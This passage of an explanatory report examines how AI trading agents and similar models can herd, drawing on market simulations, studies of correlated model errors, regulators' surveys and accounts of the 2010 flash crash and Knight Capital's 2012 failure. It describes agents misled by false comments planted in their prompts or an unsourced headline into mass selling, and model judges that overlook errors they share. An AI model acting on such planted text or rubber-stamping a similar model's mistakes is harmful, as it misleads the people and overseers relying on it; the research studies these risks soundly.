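Acting alike is useful when the agents' shared judgment is right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Agents running on a single model family (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0) received a rough estimate of the true value and traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The larger the agents' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When they were the only traders, the price was off by an average of 1.3 to 2.1.

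The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in every round. According to all eight, the estimate was 25–30% too high and agents should trade on a lower figure. If the estimate was 120 and the price was 100, an agent that followed the comments would value the asset at about 92 to 96 and sell. With only agents trading, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

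This was an extreme test because the comments were instructions as well as claims. Three models are also too few to show that capability made matters worse. Ross and colleagues didn't test a market that mixed model families. Their theory implies that mixing would have helped little, because it removes only the similarity that comes from sharing a model, and the agents would still have read the same false comments.

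### From a shared view to a wave of selling

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, simulates investment apps in which an agent manages each client's savings. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli set the similarity of the agents' opinions using measurements of real models, including those by Ross and colleagues. The market has 20 stocks, with underlying returns resampled from 33 years of American share prices. In the standard version, the agents manage 5% of the market.

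Each agent starts with a view of every stock, which is partly common to all models, partly specific to its provider's model and partly specific to the client. It adjusts the client's portfolio to fit that view, and an automatic risk check then runs every day. For half of the agents, the check includes a volatility target, which cuts the client's shareholdings when prices swing too much. For example, a client who normally keeps 60% of the portfolio in shares has a volatility target of 12% a year. If measured volatility rises to 16%, the check multiplies the holding by 12/16, and the agent sells until shares make up 45% of the portfolio.

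In the standard version, the agent sells immediately. The sales push prices down, the fall raises measured volatility, and the next day's check triggers more sales for every client with a similar target. Some agents also halve a client's shareholdings once the portfolio has lost 15% from its peak, which adds to the selling. Kohli compares this loop to the automatic selling of October 1987 and August 2007.

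The agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors. In the model, two clients' views have a correlation of 0.6 if they use the same provider and 0.29 if they use different ones. One chatbot has about 80% of users, so two randomly chosen clients share a provider 66% of the time. The average correlation is therefore (0.66 × 0.6) + (0.34 × 0.29), or about 0.49, and the effective number of independent investors can't exceed 1/0.49, or about 2.0. Ten equal providers would raise this limit to about 3.1, and an unlimited number would raise it to 3.5.

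Such similar views did not cause market-wide selling in Kohli's model. The main measure of extreme selling is how far the agents' own trades push down the whole market over five days, in the worst 1% of cases. This fall was about 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. It did not rise as Kohli moved from giving agents fully independent views to having them all use a single provider.

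An agent with a negative view of one stock usually sells it to buy another, so similar views crowd clients into the same stocks, but the purchases and sales largely cancel out across the market. When Kohli made the agents act more strongly on their views, the distortion of individual prices relative to the market grew from 3.3% to 4.5%, but extreme market-wide selling hardly changed. The risk checks, by contrast, can produce instructions for nearly every client to sell shares for cash on the same day.

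Kohli also compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. The always-on agents produced between 1.5 and 1.9 times as much extreme selling. The margin of error is wide. At a 5% market share, the estimated ratio was 1.82 plus or minus 0.79.

### Varying the rules or the models

Kohli tested several remedies on the same simulated clients and price histories:

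| Change | Effect on extreme market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% (±5) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Cap agents' trades at 10% of daily volume once they pass 20% | −35% (±4) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings helps because clients then reach their limits at different times, but the best remedy depends on which rule the agents use. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut extreme selling by 65%, while slowing trading cut it by 19%. When every agent used the 15% loss rule, slowing trading cut extreme selling by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss at different times.

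Provider diversity helped when only one provider was faulty. Temporary false pessimism in the model that served 80% of agents lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the same fault occurred in one of ten equal providers. When the pessimism affected every provider, the market fell by a little over 1.2% regardless of how the agents were divided among them.

Kohli also recommends model diversity to reduce crowding in individual stocks, but the results support this only weakly. With ten equal providers, crowding changed by −1% (±3), or by −5% (±3) among the bolder agents. Giving clients more personal advice reduced crowding by 10% to 15%.

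Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, made a similar comparison using real language models' decisions. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 108 snapshots of a stock position, half of them with an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. When the headline was included, the models sold in 77% to 100% of cases, almost always the whole position. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in one stock, with agents that bought and sold as often as the models had.

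Mixing the three models did not protect this market from the false headline. With 200 agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs, whether all the agents followed DeepSeek's decisions or the population was mixed. Staggering the agents' decisions prevented most crashes with 400 agents, but not with 600. When 400 agents decided at individual intervals of one to ten minutes, instead of all within the same four minutes, the crash rate dropped from 100% to 13%. With 600 staggered agents, it was 97%.

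Mixing models helped more when the crash began with a fall in price than when it began with the headline, because the three models reacted differently to falling prices but similarly to the headline. A crash that would have reached 9.2% without any agents reached 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 12.8% with a mixed population. The fall was smaller with the mixed population because a third of its agents ran on Luna, which never sold in response to a price fall alone.

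Identical risk rules were worse than any of the models. When Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss that sold its position after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each group's sales lowered the price enough to trigger the next group's stop-losses.

### Which results depend on the model

Several of Kohli's figures depend on how the model is calibrated. The estimate of two effective deciders assumes that 40% of the variation in each agent's view is personal to the client, and Kohli cites no measurement of this. If the personal share were 80%, the estimate would be about six. The provider shares describe people's use of chatbots in general, not for investment advice. The size of the extreme selling is also uncertain, because it was 1.4% in one set of runs and almost 2% in another under what appear to be the same settings. Kohli estimates that agents managing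 10% of the market would have deepened its 40% fall in 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, but data on such agents' trades do not yet exist at scale.

The benefit of the combined remedies depends less on calibration. They cut extreme selling by 59% to 70% in 14 variations, which included different assumptions about how strongly trades move prices and how quickly the effect fades. But every variation kept the risk checks that the remedies are meant to spread out, so the results do not show that such checks cause most market-wide selling in reality.

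Other results depend on how the model relates the size of a sale to its effect on price. Waves of selling fade in Kohli's standard market because the effect grows with the square root of the sale's size. If the effect were proportional to size, the loop gain would rise with the agents' share of the market and could reach 1. The square-root rule also explains the strange result that independent views sometimes led to more extreme selling than identical ones. That difference mostly disappeared when price effects were proportional.

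Similar views cause little market-wide selling among Kohli's agents because the agents mostly compare stocks with one another. If a popular model's output instead led its users to leave the stock market altogether, their sales would not cancel out, as the test with false pessimism shows. In a market with only one asset, such as the one Ross and colleagues built, any shared wish to sell is market-wide.

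This explains much of why the two papers differ on diversity. Both conclude that adding providers is a weak remedy. Ross and colleagues find that models from different companies are too alike, so they ask whether developers could make models that differ more, for example by training for varied behaviour or altering the inputs. In Kohli's model, the agents' risk rules would set off market-wide selling even if their views were completely independent. Adding random noise to each agent's view made things worse, and the highest level of noise increased clients' trading about tenfold and extreme selling by 12%.

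Kohli took the correlation between providers from Ross and colleagues, so the agreement between the two papers does not amount to two independent findings. Neither paper tested a market in which language models from several companies traded many assets.

### Faster crises or calmer traders

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to argue that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their game, each institution chooses either to run, for example by selling assets, or to stay, and its best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose an institution that stays gains $10 million if the others stay and loses $30 million if they run, while one that runs breaks even. An institution should then stay only if it is more than 75% sure that the others will.

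People with different and incomplete information may take days to reach that point, and they reach it at different times. AI systems with precise readings of the same data can predict what the others will do and all act at once, leaving the authorities little time to step in. But Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that AI can absorb small shocks, so markets may be calmer from day to day even as extreme losses become more likely. Kohli's simulation partly fits this pattern. Agents managing 15% of the market left its ordinary volatility almost unchanged, at 19.7% instead of 19.5%, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the extra selling.

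AI agents might steady markets because people often sell when others are selling, and many agents seem less inclined to do so. Hansen and Lee's AI traders mostly did not follow other traders. Wang and Saxena's Luna agents did not react to falling prices, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) cites an earlier study, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), as evidence that language models trade more rationally than people in controlled settings.

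*Dissecting AI Trading* found that agents in a simulated market produced bubbles much as human investors do. The agents switched from judging what an asset was worth to chasing its rising price. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), agents played depositors in a bank that would fail if too many withdrew. It failed in 77% of cases on average, and letting the agents form coalitions cut this to 26%. Agents are therefore not immune to bank runs, though the 77% figure does not show that people would have done better.

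A single sentence in an agent's prompt can also affect how steadily it trades. *Dissecting AI Trading* reports that prompts designed to stop agents from expecting past price rises to continue made bubbles much smaller. In Wang and Saxena's market, 400 Luna agents with the original prompt never turned a moderate wave of selling into a crash. When the researchers changed the prompt to assign the agents five different types of investor, including a momentum trader who follows price trends, the same selling ended in a crash every time.

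## Measurements and surveys of systems in use

Kohli's simulation assigned 80% of investors to one chatbot, and other simulated markets ran every agent on the same model. Measurements are needed to show how closely real firms resemble these simulations. Researchers have compared the mistakes of different models and counted very short crashes in share prices, and regulators have asked banks and insurers how they use AI. Most of these figures describe conditions in which a cascade could start, rather than how many cascades have occurred.

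### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim and colleagues who compared designs of agent teams) compared models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. The other came from a leaderboard at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, with 349 models and 12,032 questions. Good models often agree because they are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

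Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so when two models both answer wrong, they would pick the same answer a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong answers, and the average pair agreed on 42% of those they both got wrong, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

Suppose a firm uses one model to check another and accepts any answer on which they agree. Suppose also that both models are wrong on the same 10 questions in every 100. The firm would accept about three wrong answers if the models chose their wrong answers at random, but six if they agreed at the Helm rate.

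Models from the same company agreed on more of their shared errors than equally accurate models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Ross and colleagues' comparison of trading models was too small to detect a 2-point effect. On Helm, accuracy made more difference than company. Two models from different companies agreed on about 60% of their shared errors if both had average accuracy, and on about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

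Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A customer who bought both to get a second opinion would have gained almost nothing by it.

The result for accurate models is hard to interpret because the questions they still get wrong may have one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistaken answer key. Either would lead strong models to give the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores question difficulty. Goel and colleagues, whose work they cite, used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If tempting answers are the cause, the practical problem remains, since a second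 model will give the same wrong answers.

### Similar models as judges and recruiters

Developers often have one model grade the answers of others. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and compared its grades with the answer key. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A firm that has one model supervise another may therefore see a low error rate partly because the two make the same mistakes. The researchers advise checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

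They also had 20 models, the newest from 2024, score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the scores in a simulated job market. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. If all 20 had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter and left out the other 75%. With 20 different models, about 20% got no interview. Some of them were probably unsuited to the job, so this is not a 20% error rate.

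In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. The firms did worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory suggests. They did best when they used the newest models from several companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but in this case their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Applicants who found work were better off when firms shared one model, because the people it favoured had several offers and could choose the job they liked most. But with a shared model, applicants who applied to 30 firms were only about twice as likely to be hired as those who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

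### Items that every service gets wrong

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial services in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They drew on an audit by Chen and colleagues, who ran eleven standard test sets through services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others between 2020 and 2022, with three services for each task. The researchers call it a "systemic failure" when all three get the same item wrong, because switching services would not then help a person whose voice the first one couldn't understand.

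If the services made their mistakes independently, the rate of systemic failure would be the product of their error rates. The measured rate was higher in all eleven test sets, and these three are typical of the pattern:

| Task and test set | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
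| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Part of the gap may arise because some items are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for this, arguing that difficulty depends on who is judging. They report having no trouble labelling a sample of faces that all three services had misread.

Competition did little to correct systemic failures, the items that all three services got wrong. When one service improved from one year to the next, these items made up about 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct. In one year, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 mistakes on the WAIMAI texts, and none of them was a systemic failure.

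On photographs of skin disease, qualified dermatologists' right and wrong answers coincided even more than the models' did. The models' answers coincided more on darker skin than on lighter skin, but the doctors' answers did not show this difference. Adding a human expert may bring in different mistakes, but the mistakes of experts on a panel are not independent of one another either.

The study tested real services on items from test sets, so it doesn't show how many customers were failed by every service. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had still done relatively little work on firms that share an algorithm. New York City requires employers to audit their hiring algorithms, but an audit of one employer can't show whether the applicants it rejected were also rejected everywhere else.

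### Crashes that last a second

Trading algorithms react to one another all day, and exchanges record every trade, so researchers can study possible failures more closely in share prices. A mini flash crash is a sharp fall or rise in one share's price within about a second. The detection rule devised by the data company Nanex requires the price to move in the same direction at least ten times in a row, and by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds.

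The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted more than 18,000 of these events in five years, according to a blog post by the software company Progress. With about 252 trading days a year, that averages about 14 per trading day. The post gives an average of almost ten, which is correct only if weekends and holidays count as trading days.

Other researchers dispute the cause that Johnson and colleagues named in the title of their paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) examined the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011 and attributed the crashes to market rules and the splitting of trade among many exchanges. American rules require a trader to respect the best price on every exchange, but not the second-best. With an "intermarket sweep order", a trader can take those best prices and fill the rest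 of the order on a single exchange.

Suppose buyers on exchange A want 100 shares at $50, another 100 at $49.90, and so on down in ten-cent steps. On exchange B, buyers want 100 shares at $50 and 5,000 at $49.99. A trader who sweeps 1,200 shares must sell 100 on B, but can sell the other 1,100 on A, where the price falls in ten steps to $49. This 2% drop meets Nanex's definition, although one order caused it and buyers on B were offering $49.99 throughout.

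Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single market order (an order to trade at whatever price is available) caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the events they studied. Such a crash can happen without a feedback loop. They also found that large orders, and therefore mini crashes, become more frequent in a financial crisis, so an increase in mini crashes does not necessarily mean that algorithms are interacting more.

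The two explanations overlap, because how far an order moves the price depends on both its size and how many offers are waiting to meet it. If fast traders have just withdrawn their offers, a modest order can cause a crash, and an algorithm may have sent that order. The 60% figure is good evidence against a long chain of reactions in most mini crashes, but algorithms may still have contributed to them, and up to 40% of the events remain unexplained. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, studied what fast traders did around 1.5-second crashes in 74 Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010, and called their behaviour "ambiguous".

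In calmer conditions, algorithmic trading appears to benefit investors. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automatic price quotes in 2003. The exchange switched shares over in stages, so the economists could compare shares that had changed with shares that had not. More algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, mainly for large companies, so investors could trade more cheaply. The economists did not determine whether this would hold in a turbulent or falling market.

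Brogaard and colleagues studied how high-frequency traders behave during sharp price moves in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018). When one share's price moved sharply, these traders on average traded against the move and steadied the price. When several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity from the market than they supplied. Studying only single-share crashes would therefore overstate how much these traders steady prices in a market-wide cascade.

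### How much firms let AI decide

Conventional programs have traded on their own for decades, but AI agents mostly have not. The newest figures for Britain come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, and 105 completed the full questionnaire, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

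The previous survey, in 2024, found that the system made fully autonomous decisions in 2% of AI uses. The new figure, also 2%, is a share of firms, and a firm with one autonomous agent counts the same as a firm with a thousand. The matching figures are therefore not evidence that the level of autonomy stayed the same.

Fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting their plans, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

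These are the firms' own descriptions to their regulators, and firms have reasons to describe their agents as well supervised. By comparison, HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that 13% of financial institutions in Hong Kong used agentic AI and another 56% planned to, according to a survey carried out between January and July 2026. British and Hong Kong banks may differ, but much of the gap between 80% and 13% is probably due to differences in what each survey counted as an agent.

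If people do make the final decisions, firms' agents affect one another more slowly than in the simulated markets, but perhaps not much less strongly. A hundred fund managers who all accept the same model's advice will sell together, as its agents would, but later. The published figures omit how often people reject an agent's recommendation, which would measure their independence better than the number of firms that keep a person in charge.

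### Shared suppliers

Dependence on a few suppliers has probably grown. The 2024 figures below come from Lewis Silkin (2024) and the 2026 figures from its later article:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses (2024) or systems (2026) supplied by third parties | about 33% | 39% |
| Three largest cloud providers' share | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model providers' share | 44% | 54% |

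Different firms answered in the two years (118 in 2024, according to the Bank of England), and some questions changed, so the trend is less certain than the figures in either column. The last two rows count relationships between firms and suppliers, so a bank that sends a supplier ten queries a day counts the same as one that sends ten million.

The top-three share is also a poor guide to how often two firms depend on the same model supplier. If three suppliers split the 54% equally, two relationships picked at random would involve the same one of them about 10% of the time, compared with about 29% if one supplier held nearly all of it. Firms with the same supplier may also use different models, and models from different suppliers may give the same wrong answers, as they did on Helm.

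An outage or faulty update at a shared supplier can also cause simultaneous failures, even among systems that would make different decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record comments from a group in which firms and regulators discuss AI. Members noted that suppliers often change their products at short notice and that failures can be correlated within and between firms "even where the underlying AI models differ". These are opinions from people in the industry, not measurements, but the survey gives some reason to take them seriously. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on vendor assurances and contracts for their most important third-party systems. Only 24% claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, according to 凤凰网, and Lewis Silkin notes that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving their cloud provider.

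Worldwide figures are scarcer. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed indicators for tracking AI in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Some are indirect, for vulnerabilities that authorities can't observe directly. The FSB found that many authorities were still at an early stage of this monitoring and had trouble collecting data, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

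The CCAF's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey led from Cambridge University with the International Monetary Fund as a partner, found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI. It also found that 40% of firms had reached an advanced stage, compared with 20% of regulators. These adoption rates do not show whether the firms' systems interact.

The Bank of England's simulations will test for herding among AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Knowing how often someone had stopped a firm's agents from causing trouble would help the Bank judge the results, but firms seldom publish such cases. Legal 500 reports that in October 2026 the FCA confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Firms will still have to recognise near misses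 to report them, which is difficult when the other half of the feedback loop is in a competitor's systems.

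## Accident reports from financial markets

After a serious market accident, regulators can demand trading records from every firm involved, so they can see both sides of a feedback loop. They did this after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down 998.5 points on the day, or about 9%.

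The official report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that oversee American futures and share trading. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *Journal of Finance*, 2017) quotes the report's main passages and uses the records of individual accounts to examine what the fastest traders did.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

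The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. Each contract represented about $55,000 in shares. Prices had been falling for most of the day because of worries about Greek government debt, and traders were posting fewer offers to buy than usual.

At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm, which the press named as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size, which the firm made partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

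At first, three groups bought the contracts: long-term investors, arbitrageurs (who profit from price gaps between markets) and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much. Once the high-frequency traders had bought about as much as they were willing to hold, they began selling too. This looks like herding caused by similarities between the programs, which probably had similar limits on their holdings.

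With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders sold largely to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, or 49% of the market's total, but ended up holding only about 200 more. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. It created a feedback loop with the selling program, which sold faster when trading was heavier. If each contract the program sold changed hands n times within a minute, counting the first sale, those trades would make the program sell another 0.09n contracts. The loop gain would then be 0.45 if n were 5 and 1.08 if n were 12. The actual gain is uncertain because total volume doesn't show how often a typical contract changed hands. But the market traded about 55,000 contracts in those 14 seconds, and after a full minute at that pace the program would have tried to sell more than 20,000 in the next minute.

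Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the share market by buying futures, which had become cheap, and selling the matching shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index. From the start of 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini and SPY each fell by about 3%. This link is a dependency because a futures price that one program had pushed down became an input to share trading.

By 2:45:28, the standing orders to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. They do this when a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level) would otherwise move the price beyond a set limit, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or just over half a per cent. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied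 when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise.

The selling program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when trading paused, and it sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering. It did much less damage once buyers had returned, which suggests that the shortage of buyers mattered more than the size of the order. This doesn't prove that the pause brought buyers back, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

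Many individual shares were still falling. Trading firms' systems had stopped automatically after the unusual price moves, and staff had to judge whether the prices were real and whether to continue. Some firms traded less, and others left the market. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but the firms were herding again, and so many pulled back at once that few buyers remained. Brokers that usually fill small investors' orders from their own holdings sent most of those orders to the exchanges instead. Falling prices also triggered small investors' stop orders, which lowered prices further in a second feedback loop.

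Some of these orders met "stub quotes", offers to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000 that market makers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, sold for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The regulators concluded that buyers and sellers had returned after having time to check their data and systems.

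### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade made during regular hours on the day of the crash and the three days before. The trades came from more than 15,000 accounts. The researchers picked out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower accounts of the same type, which the study calls market makers, never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed an order for 75,000.

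The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as the price moved. The high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the previous days. Within any one second, they tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. One explanation is that a faster trader can accept the last offers at an old price before a slower one can withdraw them. The market makers, who normally bought as the price fell, changed their behaviour during the crash.

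Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts as the price dropped sharply, but they reduced their holdings quickly every day, so someone watching them for unusual behaviour might have seen nothing wrong. In a draft from May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the summary of the published version, they claim only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change.

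The study can't establish what caused the fall, because prices and holdings affect each other. It is also not an independent check on the official report, which drew partly on an early version of it. But it suggests that "hot potato" trading, in which contracts are passed back and forth, was ordinary for high-frequency traders, who accounted for 34% of trading on the three earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. The selling program's rule made this trading dangerous by treating volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, told a conference that in volatile markets, high volume was not necessarily a reliable sign that there were buyers willing to hold what they bought.

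### Other suspects

Eric Hunsader, the head of the data company Nanex, called the investment firm's program a red herring. He told Euromoney that the fault lay with a trader who bought 3,000 of the firm's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up the buy orders at all ten price levels in the E-mini market. Related funds and shares then had to reprice immediately, and the resulting flood of data overwhelmed the systems that process it.

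Ten price levels amount to 2.5 index points, or about 0.2%, so this sale could directly explain only a small part of a 3% fall. The rest would have to come from other traders' reactions in a market with very few buyers, as in the official account. Nanex's theory therefore differs from that account mainly in what triggered the fall.

Nanex also argued that the investment firm's program never sent orders that would trade immediately, and so did not push the price down itself. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. But they also doubted the official account, arguing that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash, in which case arbitrage can't fully explain how the fall spread to shares.

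In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 crimes that included spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, so that other traders see a false picture of supply and demand. Sarao had modified commercial trading software to do this automatically. Before the crash, he had orders in the market to sell about $200 million worth of E-minis, and he replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

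The CFTC held Sarao at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between sellers and buyers that day. His orders could have misled any program that used the list of waiting orders to predict prices, which would be another failure through a dependency. His guilty plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not that he had caused the crash. The authorities said he had been spoofing since 2009, and no crash of this kind followed on the other days. His orders may have weakened a market that was already short of buyers, but they can't have been enough to cause the crash on their own.

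### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders into the American share market. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. This account comes from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

One of Knight's programs, a router, took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones to send to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which cut off the feedback Power Peg needed in order to stop. Knight didn't test Power Peg again after the change.

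In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's on-switch for the new code. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

Just after 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

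When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders for customers who had already received all their shares. Another part of Knight's system recorded these orders as complete but didn't pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

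Knight had people monitoring its trading, and senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring program did not display limits, raised no alarms and couldn't stop orders. It also ran late and gave wrong figures when trading was heavy. Since the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones had come from. These grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a $2 million limit connected to the router would have stopped the trading almost at once.

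Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there as well. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault, but here the new code was all that stopped the old function from running. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders even if nobody had found the cause. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

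The error passed from server to router to exchange, each of which acted on what it received, but did not cause a general crash. Knight contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks. In 37 of these, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

The mix of Knight's trades probably limited the damage. Knight bought some shares and sold others in nearly equal amounts, so its net purchases were only about $350 million, whereas the investment firm in 2010 sold $4.1 billion of contracts on the whole index. Other traders also had a reason to trade against the price moves, because they could profit by selling to Knight at high prices and buying from it at low ones. Power Peg didn't send more orders in response to their trades, so a feedback loop like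 the one between volume and sales in 2010 couldn't develop.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when real trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

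### Funds that sold together in August 2007

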